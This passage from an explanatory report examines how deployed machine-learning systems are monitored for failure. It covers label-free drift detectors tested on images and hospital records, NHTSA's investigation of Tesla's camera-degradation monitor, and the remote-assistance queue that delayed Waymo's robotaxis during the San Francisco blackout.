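Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on CIFAR-10.1 and on the new hospital's tissue images in Camelyon17. Both shifts reduce accuracy, so a good monitor should raise an alarm every time. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each method did so, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 images:

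| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| D3M | 40, 45, 74 | 89, 93, 99 |
| Detectron | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 |
| Deep ensemble | 33, 52, 68 | 14, 26, 82 |
| Test on the classifier's probabilities | 7, 5, 12 | 16, 38, 87 |
| Test on Mahalanobis distances | 5, 3, 4 | 16, 40, 89 |
| Network that tells old images from new | 3, 4, 4 | 11, 59, 59 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the three methods that use prediction uncertainty did far better than the three that only test for a difference between batches. On Camelyon17, most of the others did nearly as well once they had 50 images, probably because a new hospital's staining changes the whole image. D3M and Detectron therefore have the greatest advantage when the shift is subtle or the batch is small.

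The comparison between D3M and Detectron favors D3M, whose results allow a false alarm rate of 10%. The figures for Detectron and the other methods are identical to those in Ginsberg's thesis, which held the rate to 5%. Detectron would probably have detected more at 10%. Even at 5%, a second version of Detectron, which measures how evenly the copies' combined probabilities are spread, reached 92% on CIFAR-10.1 with 50 images.

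D3M's results also varied a lot between training runs. On heart disease records from new countries, it detected 38% of shifted batches of 10 patients, 25% of batches of 20 and 69% of batches of 50, with standard deviations of 19, 28 and 33 points. The drop from 38% to 25% when the batch doubled is a sign of how noisy these figures are. Nguyen and colleagues call this variance a shortcoming. With batches of 200 inputs, the detection rate was at least 99% on all three datasets.

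Two choices make the results look better than a hospital should expect. The team left out training runs in which the false alarm rate on familiar data exceeded 10%. A hospital could do the same before release, since this check needs only familiar data. But the team also chose settings partly for how well they detected the shifted data, which engineers preparing for an unknown shift would not have.

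The most realistic test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. A network received about 900 facts per patient, including laboratory results from the first 48 hours, and predicted who would die within 14 days. The team trained it on patients from before mid-2017 and ran it on patients from each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly fell, even though the death rate rose from 3.5% in late 2019 to 4.5% in early 2020. D3M correctly raised few alarms, while some rival methods raised more.

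In a second experiment, the team trained the network only on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell clearly as the share of old patients grew, and D3M and every other method detected the change. The shift was large, with a death rate of 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, and anyone could have detected it from the patients' ages alone. The test by year is more useful because it shows that D3M can go through several years of ordinary change without raising an alarm.

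D3M could spare a hospital at most two weeks of bad predictions on this task. The seven hospitals contributed roughly 100 patients a day, so a batch of 200 would fill in about two days, whereas the true outcomes arrive after 14 days. The benefit could be much greater where outcomes take months or never arrive.

### Why no such monitor can always succeed

In two hypothetical worlds, a hospital receives the same batch of patients, with the same temperatures, blood tests and ages. In one, the model's answers are as accurate as ever. In the other, the disease behaves differently and half the answers are wrong. A monitor without labels receives only the inputs and the model's outputs, which are identical in both worlds, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either. If it detects the failure 80% of the time, it also raises a false alarm 80% of the time when nothing is wrong. More patients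 or a larger network would not help, because the worlds differ only in information that the monitor never receives.

The sepsis alert shows how this can happen in practice. In the following invented example, a model flags every patient with a fever. The share of patients with a fever then rises from 24% to 38%, for one of two reasons:

| Per 100 patients | Fever, sepsis | Fever, no sepsis | No fever, sepsis | No fever, no sepsis | Wrong decisions |
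|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16 | 8 | 4 | 72 | 12 |
| After, if sepsis is more common | 32 | 6 | 8 | 54 | 14 |
| After, if a new virus causes fever | 16 | 22 | 4 | 58 | 26 |

If sepsis has become more common (label shift), the model is nearly as accurate as before and the hospital needs the extra alerts. If a virus is causing the extra fevers, all 14 additional alerts are false. Software that records only temperatures and alerts would record the same data in both cases.

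Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if someone knows the old data perfectly, including the labels, and the exact distribution of the new inputs, they can calculate an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if a further assumption determines how the right answers now depend on the inputs. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, but they give different results, so no single method can be right under both. In the example above, covariate shift would mean that a patient with a fever is as likely to have sepsis as before, and about 16 decisions in 100 would be wrong instead of 14.

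Methods that don't use labels can still work well on the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose one that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar inputs below it equals the model's error rate on those inputs. If the model is wrong on 10% of familiar inputs, 10% of them fall below the threshold. If 25% of the new inputs then fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. In their tests on images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But by their own proof, the method must fail on some shifts, and there is no way to tell which ones from the unlabeled data.

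### What D3M has to assume

D3M's theory assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept shift. The Michigan case violated this assumption. D3M might still have raised an alarm there because the patients also changed, but its theory gives no reason to expect one.

The theory also requires a sufficiently flexible family of models. Ginsberg gives the example of points separated by a curved boundary. If the alternatives can only be straight lines, those that fit the training data may all agree about the new points and all be wrong. The model must also be accurate at the start. When it is poorly trained, the alternatives may disagree with it more on familiar data than on new data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the detection rate is about as low as the false alarm rate, however many inputs arrive.

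When these assumptions hold, a fall in accuracy always comes with more disagreement, since the true rule is one of the alternatives that disagree with the model. But disagreement can also rise without a fall in accuracy, causing a false alarm, because an alternative may disagree about inputs that the model still gets right.

Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which a rise in disagreement between two models would prove that accuracy had fallen, but it can be met only in a trivial case. The rise must be at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error rate on familiar data and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which the two models disagree are one such set, so the disagreement rate can't rise by more than κ, which is less than 2(κ + ε) unless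 κ and ε are both zero.

The formal limit on false alarms has a similar gap. It covers shifts in which no accurate alternative model disagrees with the original more than before, which are not the same as shifts in which the original stays accurate. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless change therefore comes from experiments such as the one on hospital records by year.

### A changed population or a broken pipeline

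Even when an alarm is correct, engineers cannot tell from it what to repair. In the music-streaming example, reweighting old customers gave a good estimate of performance when behavior had changed and a bad one when a database link had failed. Leest and colleagues also tried a method that assumed the opposite, that the records had changed and the customers had not. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 after the failed link, but by 0.41 after a real change in behavior. In that case, an estimate that assumed no change would have been off by only 0.12.

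Their solution is to collect information about the pipeline as well as the data. Software can record whether each database link succeeded, how old a stored summary is, and which version of a calculation produced a number. Engineers then reproduce the observed faults in old data with known outcomes. They reweight the old customers to resemble the current ones, using only features that the faults did not affect, and measure the model's performance on the resulting data. In tests on 12 public datasets with missing values, the F1 estimate was off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 for reweighting alone and 0.048 for assuming no change.

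The same procedure can estimate how much each repair would help. In a simulated 12-week case, a failed link affected many customers in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, the method correctly identified fixing a mix-up of monetary units as the most valuable repair, whereas ignoring the change in customers made that repair look slightly harmful. In week 12, restoring an outdated summary of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score.

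The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who canceled nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause. They also simulated the faults and, in most experiments, assumed engineers had already identified them. Estimates got worse as more faults went unidentified, so the approach will be most useful to organizations that already keep good records of their software.

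Hospitals have similar faults. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a records system can change how the system defines a variable, and that a more sensitive blood test can change what a detectable level means. A drift monitor might flag either one, but someone who knows about the change could explain the alarm in minutes.

### What people still have to supply

No one can be sure from unlabeled data alone whether a model is failing, so someone has to check a sample of its answers. If a classifier is 87% accurate, a random sample of 100 answers will contain 13 errors on average. An alarm set to go off at 18 or more errors would go off falsely for about 10% of such samples. If accuracy fell to 77%, as it did for Ginsberg's network on CIFAR-10.1, the alarm would go off about 91% of the time.

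D3M also detected 91% of CIFAR-10.1 batches with 100 images at that false alarm level. The comparison is rough because D3M monitored a different network, but it suggests that on a favorable shift, a monitor without labels can be about as sensitive as a person who checks every image in the batch, with almost no human effort. Unlike the monitor, the person can also detect errors when the right answers have changed. It would be sensible to run D3M continuously and have people check a small random sample on a schedule, including in weeks without an alarm.

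Rabanser and colleagues train a network to distinguish new inputs from old ones, then ask people to label the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. If the original model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. They found that this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were inputs. But accuracy on the most unusual cases may exaggerate the overall loss, so a random sample is better for estimating it. That sample would have to be large for the hospital patients in D3M's test, since only about four in 100 died.

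The next task is diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues divide it between doctors and nurses, who should report when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgment, and a committee that tracks changes in equipment, software, patients and treatment. They also suggest running a model at a new site without showing staff its output until the committee has checked it there. In the Michigan case, the staff knew that a new disease had arrived, information that a monitor of inputs and outputs would have lacked.

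The remedy depends on the diagnosis. If a database link has failed, engineers should repair it, since retraining would fit the model to the faulty data. If the population has changed but the right answers have not, reweighting or retraining on old labels may be enough. If the right answers have changed, old labels are misleading, so the hospital must collect new ones and may have to switch the model off in the meantime.

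That last decision depends on more than accuracy. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources, and that procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit Covid-19 patients. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that committees could review D3M's alarms periodically, but a monthly meeting would waste most of the time that an early alarm saves. Someone therefore needs the authority to act between meetings. However, Ginsberg warns that if a sensitive monitor keeps a useful model out of one hospital while others use it, patients at that hospital may receive worse care.

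## Tesla's system for detecting that its cameras cannot see

Since 2021, Tesla cars on public roads have had a monitor meant to detect when their cameras cannot see. A hospital monitor can take two days to collect data from a batch of patients before it raises an alarm, but a camera monitor has only seconds because a car on a highway covers about 30 meters every second. American safety investigators are examining crashes in which Tesla's monitor gave no useful warning.

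The monitor is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person in the driver's seat supervises. Tesla's cars once combined cameras with a forward-facing radar. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone, so neural networks had to find other vehicles, pedestrians and the path ahead from images. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that Tesla also added a "degradation detection system" at that time, installing it in new and existing cars through a software update.

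The system has to recognize when the camera images have become too poor to drive by and warn the driver in time to act. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA's July 2 letter to Tesla, lists glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions of concern. It excludes ordinary rain and darkness because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

Little is public about how the system works, but the agency's questions give an outline. The agency asked about two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asked how many training examples each had, how many of those showed fog, glare or dust, and what threshold triggers each component. These are questions about a classifier, so the monitor seems to be a trained model too, using the same cameras as the driving software.

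The letter also asks how long each stage of a warning takes. Some time passes between fog coming into view and the system recognizing it. More may pass before the system alerts the driver, and still more before it hands over control. The driver starts to react only after the alert.

### What the investigators found

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 because of four crashes. TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) reports that the number of crashes had risen to nine by March 18, 2026, when the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. One person had died and another was injured. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million in 2024. It also covers six more recent incidents that may be related. According to Just Auto, the agency must complete this step before it can pursue a recall.

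In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

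The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report on the crash on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. The company later judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Even by the estimate of Tesla, which had the most reason to be generous, the update would presumably not have changed the other six. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

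According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough called "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes. Tesla made this claim eleven months before the agency published its findings, so it was not responding to them. The claim is partly plausible. Cameras normally compress the sensor's readings into a picture that looks good to people, which can erase faint contrast near a bright light. Software that uses the raw readings might recover that contrast, but no processing can restore detail where the sensor has reached its maximum reading or where dust has blocked the light. The agency has asked Tesla for its test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

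The July 2 letter contained 24 requests, with answers due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of them, including those for the crash details and the history of changes to the detection system. In early December 2026 the investigation still appeared to be open, with no recall or closure reported.

### How much nine crashes can show

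The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. According to a letter from US senators, published by Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automatic reporting also receives no data when a crash destroys a car's communication system, so some of the most serious crashes may be missing from its figures.

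The crashes also can't show how well the monitor works overall, because a timely warning usually leaves no crash to investigate. Nine failures would mean a detection rate of 99.9% if glare or fog had put FSD in danger 10,000 times, but only 25% if it had done so 12 times.

The agency has asked Tesla for figures that would help tell these apart, including how often each version of the monitor correctly detected poor visibility, missed it or raised a false alarm, and how many miles Tesla's cars drove each month with FSD on. It has also asked whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real cases. The monitor can fail in fairly ordinary conditions, but there is no way to tell how often from the evidence available until Tesla's answers are public.

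### When one cause disables both the model and the monitor

Suppose a driving model makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 situations and its monitor misses 1 mistake in 10. If the misses are unrelated to driving conditions, the car makes a mistake without warning the driver in 1 of every 10,000 situations (1/1,000 × 1/10). But if glare causes the mistakes and also disables the monitor, the monitor misses nearly all of them, and the rate of mistakes without a warning approaches 1 in 1,000, the same as with no monitor.

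Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Most systems fall somewhere between the two extremes. Let p be the model's failure rate, β the share of its failures whose cause also disables the monitor, and m the share of the remaining failures that the monitor misses. Then

unwarned failures = p × [β + (1 − β) × m].

The table gives the number of unwarned failures per million situations when p is 1 in 1,000:

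| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Monitor misses 10% of the rest | Monitor misses 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 190 | 109 |
| 50% | 550 | 505 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A share of just 10% nearly doubles the number of failures that happen without a warning. At 50%, a monitor that misses a tenth as many of the other failures reduces total unwarned failures by only 8%. A team could spend years improving a monitor on ordinary mistakes and report excellent test results, yet barely change the number of crashes.

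A monitor built separately from the network it checks can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without working together, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two neural networks trained on similar images from the same cameras have even more in common than those programs did.

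Still, a shared camera does not make β 100%. The monitor has the easier task, since it only has to recognize that a picture is washed out, while the driving model has to find a gray car in it. Severe image damage also lowers a network's confidence more than other kinds of shift do. The most dangerous cases are probably milder ones, in which glare hides the car ahead but leaves the lane markings and most of the scene sharp, so the image still looks good enough to drive by.

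### The seconds a driver needs

FSD is a "Level 2" system on the industry's scale of automation, which means the driver must supervise it continuously. In principle, an attentive driver would notice the fog and brake without an alert. But people supervise poorly after a long time with nothing to do, and the alert matters most for a driver whose attention has wandered.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. Drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond when they had to take over, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already practiced a takeover in the same experiment, but few drivers get that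 practice on an ordinary trip.

A driver who takes over quickly may still respond poorly. In Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control at their own pace. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off.

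The following calculation shows how much a late warning helps. A car travels at 67 miles per hour (30 meters per second) toward a stopped vehicle that its software has not detected. The driver responds to the alert after either 2.7 or 5 seconds and then brakes hard, slowing by 7 meters per second every second.

| Alert before impact | Impact speed, driver responds in 2.7 seconds | Impact speed, driver responds in 5 seconds |
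|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 67 mph | 67 mph |
| 3 seconds | 62 mph | 67 mph |
| 4 seconds | 42 mph | 67 mph |
| 5 seconds | stops in time | 67 mph |
| 6 seconds | stops in time | 49 mph |
| 8 seconds | stops in time | stops in time |

A three-second warning barely helps the driver who reacts faster and does nothing for the slower one. A monitor that detected every failure one second before impact would have a perfect detection rate but prevent almost none of these crashes. A detection rate for a car therefore means little unless it counts only the failures detected by a set deadline.

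Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any studies of its effect on safety. Tesla may have a defensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often without need. But a silent yellow message is probably easy to miss when the driver is looking away from the screen.

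Tesla's messages may also have led drivers to pay less attention. When a user asked on social media whether he could text while FSD was driving, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". This was one of 15 public statements the agency asked Tesla to compare with the system's actual capabilities. The agency says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded those capabilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

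A feature can even leave drivers least able to take over when they are needed. In an e-mail to Tesla, Topka (2025), who heads the agency's defects office, objected to new functionality that might encourage drowsy drivers to turn on FSD. If people use the software more when they are tired, the average takeover time measured in alert volunteers is the wrong number to plan with. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress urged the agency to act on the misuse of Tesla's driving systems.

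Low sun and fog impair the driver's vision as well as the cameras'. The overlap is only partial, because a person can lower a visor, squint or slow down, but a driver who looks up after an alert may still need longer than usual to find the hazard. Laboratory averages from clear simulated roads do not include that delay.

### Making the warning earlier and more independent

Adding radar is the most direct way to reduce β. Automotive radar uses waves about four millimeters long, which pass through fog and dust with little loss, and sunlight does not affect it. In the 50% row of the earlier table, the system gives no warning for 550 failures per million. Adding a radar that catches only 80% of these, in any light, would leave 110, compared with the 505 left by improving the camera monitor tenfold.

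Musk has argued that radar makes the car less safe. In messages to the editor of the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, he accepted that high-resolution radar would help but said no suitable one existed. He wrote that ordinary radar "actually reduces signal/noise", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The objection has some force, because older automotive radars have poor resolution and receive echoes from bridges and signs, so engineers often programmed them to discount stationary objects. Software that brakes whenever radar and camera disagree would brake for many bridges.

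But this is mainly an argument against letting radar steer or brake the car. A monitor can respond to a disagreement more gently, by sounding a chime or easing off the accelerator, so a false alarm does less harm. Radar is also good at tracking a moving vehicle ahead, and in the additional crashes FSD either lost track of such a vehicle or never detected it.

One of the documents Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the test records behind it. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. That may be right, but the contents are not public, and the title is weak evidence of what the analysis found.

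A simpler check could use no new sensor. Software could use the date, the time, and the car's location and heading to predict, before a bend, that the sun will be low and straight ahead. This would give the driver far more than five seconds of warning. Clouds and buildings would cause many false alarms, and the method would not help with dust. For fog, a car could use weather reports, though these miss small patches.

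Another simple check counts overexposed or blurred areas in the image. Similar checks caught most poor images at the Renault plant, but factory lighting is controlled. On the road, oncoming headlights and bright sky would constantly set off a crude test. The check would also use the same camera as the driving model, but it works so differently from a neural network that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

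Engineers can also train a second model to predict failures of the first. Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2020) tested a similar approach in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their monitor, SelfOracle, relies on reconstruction error, as Pomerleau's van did. In a driving simulator with added darkness, rain, fog and snow, it predicted 77% of the times the car crashed or left the road, up to six seconds ahead.

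Six seconds would be enough for the faster driver in the table, so a monitor can share the model's camera and still give useful warnings. But this monitor missed nearly a quarter of the failures, and six seconds was the best case. Fog that covers the whole picture is also easier to detect than a patch of glare over one car. A monitor trained on real failures might do better on glare like that, since it could learn which scenes tend to precede a mistake even when the image looks normal. It would need a reliable record of past failures, which Tesla's labeling limits make difficult to collect.

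The last option is to forbid FSD in conditions where the cameras are known to perform poorly. Engineers call the permitted conditions a system's operational design domain. A ban removes the need to judge whether the model is failing at a given moment, but the car must still recognize that it has entered a forbidden condition. If it relies on its cameras for that, the same poor visibility can impair both its driving and its ability to detect the condition. A rule based on the sun's position or on radar would avoid this, but it would make FSD unavailable on many commutes at dawn and dusk. Tesla has instead marketed FSD as able to handle difficult conditions. One of the 15 statements is a company post that reads "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

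A milder restriction is to slow down as visibility worsens. A driver who responds in 2.7 seconds needs about 145 meters to stop from 67 miles per hour, but only about 57 meters from half that speed. Slowing down can be risky on a highway, where a following driver in the same fog may not expect it. But it makes a late warning somewhat useful, and the car can begin before a problem is confirmed. It also helps when no driver is ready to respond, which is always the case in Waymo's robotaxis because the person who can help is not in the car.

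## Waymo's cars and the people they ask for help

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software is uncertain about a situation, the car can send a question to a remote worker. This is deferral on a large scale, and unlike a Tesla driver, who must take over at once, the worker never has to steer. Two incidents in the winter of 2025–26 exposed different weaknesses in this use of remote help. During a power cut in San Francisco, the cars sent more questions than workers could answer promptly. About three weeks later in Austin, a car sent a sensible question and a person gave the wrong answer.

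### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the traffic cones are in an unusual pattern. The car might ask a Waymo worker, called an agent, which lane the cones close off. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what just happened. Besides answering the question, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider.

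Waymo treats an agent's answer as advice, which the software can use, delay or reject. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The software also keeps making decisions while it waits for an answer, since the road may clear. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

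After answering a request, an agent returns to a pool and receives the next one from any car in the fleet, rather than watching over particular cars. Some requests only require checking whether a car is empty or clean, while others involve finding a way around an obstacle. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before handling it. Waymo says that nobody drives its cars remotely. The closest it comes to remote driving is a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

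Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, thinks this understates the agents' role. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and says that this was part of an earlier Waymo mishap. He thinks the important question is whether the car and the agent are acceptably safe together.

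### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The newsletter Understanding AI, in a passage republished by Human Progress, called the number surprisingly small and said it suggests that the cars rarely need help.

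Nobody outside the industry can check that. Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked Waymo and six other companies how often people help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called its figures a trade secret. It also argued that the number of requests reveals little about the software, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a reasonable objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Waymo could also publish how many of them people answered.

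The staffing figure gives a rough upper limit on how often Waymo's cars get help. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars drive about 4 million miles and complete 400,000 trips. If each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, agents working without a pause could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or 3.5 per trip. The true number must be lower, because agents need breaks and some must be free to take the next request. But even a tenth of the limit would be about one request for every three trips, so the ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars is compatible with both rare and fairly frequent help.

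### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In some cases, though, the software also requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small.

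At a dark signal, the car waits for the answer, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The wait is normally short. On December 20 it grew long enough for cars to block streets. The following times come from Waymo's filing, from the city's reply in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026):

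| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars have little trouble for several hours. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
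| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about Waymo's cars. |

The surge began around sunset, and the fading light may have made the intersections harder to judge, although Waymo has not given this as the reason. The last row shows why suspending service late causes so much trouble. When a company stops taking passengers, it still has hundreds of cars on the street, and each must pass more dark signals to park or return to a depot.

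Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a stop requiring outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a later city hearing reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. Even if all 1,593 had happened at dark signals, the cars would have crossed most of the 7,000 signals without a long stop.

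The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called their dedicated Waymo hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These counts are probably low, since city staff had more urgent things to do than record incidents, but it is hard to separate the cars' effects from the blackout's.

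The driving rule was right, and the software's requests for help were mostly unnecessary. A request is a false alarm if the car would have crossed the signal safely anyway. False alarms cause almost no delay when one traffic light fails on a quiet day, because an agent confirms within seconds and the car moves on. The blackout was a covariate shift in which a rare input became common across a whole city. The same cautious setting then produced so many requests that the delay in answering them became a bigger problem than the uncertainty that prompted them.

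### How a queue forms

This arithmetic is illustrative, because Waymo has not published its request rates and the staffing figure dates from two months after the blackout. If each request takes 30 seconds, one agent can answer 120 an hour and 70 agents can answer 8,400. Suppose each car in a blackout sends a request every five minutes.

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per hour | Agents needed | With 70 agents |
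|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6,000 | 50 | The agents keep up |
| 700 | 8,400 | 70 | The agents are at their limit |
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 100 | The queue grows by 3,600 an hour |
| 3,000 | 36,000 | 300 | The queue grows by 27,600 an hour |

The queue would grow at this pace only if cars kept sending new requests while waiting. If each car waits for its answer before asking again, the growth slows and then stops. A moving car sends 12 requests an hour, so 8,400 answers an hour can keep only 700 cars moving, and each car beyond that adds one to the number standing still. With 1,000 cars in the blackout, 300 would be standing still at any moment, each waiting about two minutes for an answer. With 3,000 cars, 2,300 would be, each waiting about 16 minutes.

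The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If an answer took only ten seconds, 70 agents could handle 25,200 requests an hour, and 1,000 cars would cause no backlog. But the agents also serve Waymo's other cities, and some may not have passed the test for questions about traffic signals. Stopped cars can also block one another, so a car may still be unable to move after an agent answers.

### Why average demand is the wrong basis for staffing

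Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projections of trips and mileage, to make sure it has enough staff. This works well as long as the cars run into trouble independently, one at a parade and another behind a badly parked truck. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour on average, or 50 a minute in total. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of about 7. Seventy agents, who together can answer 140 a minute, would almost never fall behind.

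Now suppose the requests are slightly correlated, because the same storm or street closure affects several cars. For n cars that each have probability p of asking in a given minute, and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] ).

With a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 7 to 39. The average is still 50 a minute, so a planner who looked only at averages would see no change. But the agents' capacity is now only 2.3 standard deviations above the average, down from about 13, so they would fall behind fairly often.

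Independent requests also become easier to staff as a fleet grows, because random fluctuations cancel out over more cars. A low ratio of agents to cars therefore looks efficient. But when one event causes every car to send a request at once, the fluctuations no longer cancel out, and the surge grows in proportion to the fleet. Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars, according to an October 2026 headline from Claims Journal. If half of them met conditions like those in the example, the company would need 1,000 agents at once, for an event that might happen once a year.

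### What Waymo changed and what its critics want

Waymo's main remedy was to let the cars decide more on their own. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars extra context and allows them to cross dark signals "more decisively". ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain as saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at these signals. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about signals that are not working.

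Both changes make sense. The new alert uses the requests as a stream monitor, since hundreds of similar requests within a few minutes are strong evidence that something has changed. Marking a region then replaces thousands of small human decisions with one human judgment, for the whole fleet, about whether there is a blackout.

The drawback is that cars in a marked region lose a check that may sometimes have mattered. Waymo has not said how often agents told cars at dark signals to stay where they were. If they did so once in 10,000 requests, removing the check does little harm. The remedy is also specific to blackouts, so it would not have helped if the cars had all become unsure about something Waymo's engineers had not thought of, such as ash on the road or a new kind of temporary sign.

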